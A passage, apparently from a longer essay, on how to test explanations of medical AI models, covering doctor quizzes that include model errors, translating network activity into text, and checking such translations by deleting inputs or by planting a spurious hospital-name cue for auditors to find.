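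The questions should include some patients for whom the model is wrong, since the apartment experiments showed that people can follow a model well and still miss its errors. They should also differ from the examples in the explanation, so that doctors can't pass by remembering those. If doctors who got the correct explanation scored no higher than those who got none, the explanation would have failed, even if the doctors liked it.

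### From explaining networks to translating them

Some researchers have hoped to avoid simplified explanations by working out exactly what neural networks do, but a complete account of a large network's mechanisms has proved difficult. Another approach translates a network's internal activity into ordinary text.

If understanding depends on who understands, translating a network's activity into text is a sensible approach. A complete account of a large network might be as useless to people as a list of its weights, whereas anyone can read a sentence. But fluent text is also the kind of explanation that can make readers feel they understand when they don't, and a reader who can't interpret the original activity can't compare the translation with it.

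Researchers can test a text translation of a model's internal activity by changing the model's input. Suppose a model diagnoses measles, and the translation mentions the patient's rash. The researchers can delete the rash from the record and run the model again. If it still diagnoses measles with the same confidence, the translation described something that the model had registered but that made no difference to its answer.

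Omissions in a translation are harder to detect. One way is to train a model to rely on something it shouldn't, such as the name of the hospital, and give the translated text to auditors who don't know about it. If they can't work out from the text why the model's predictions change when a patient moves to another hospital, the translation has left out what they most needed to know.
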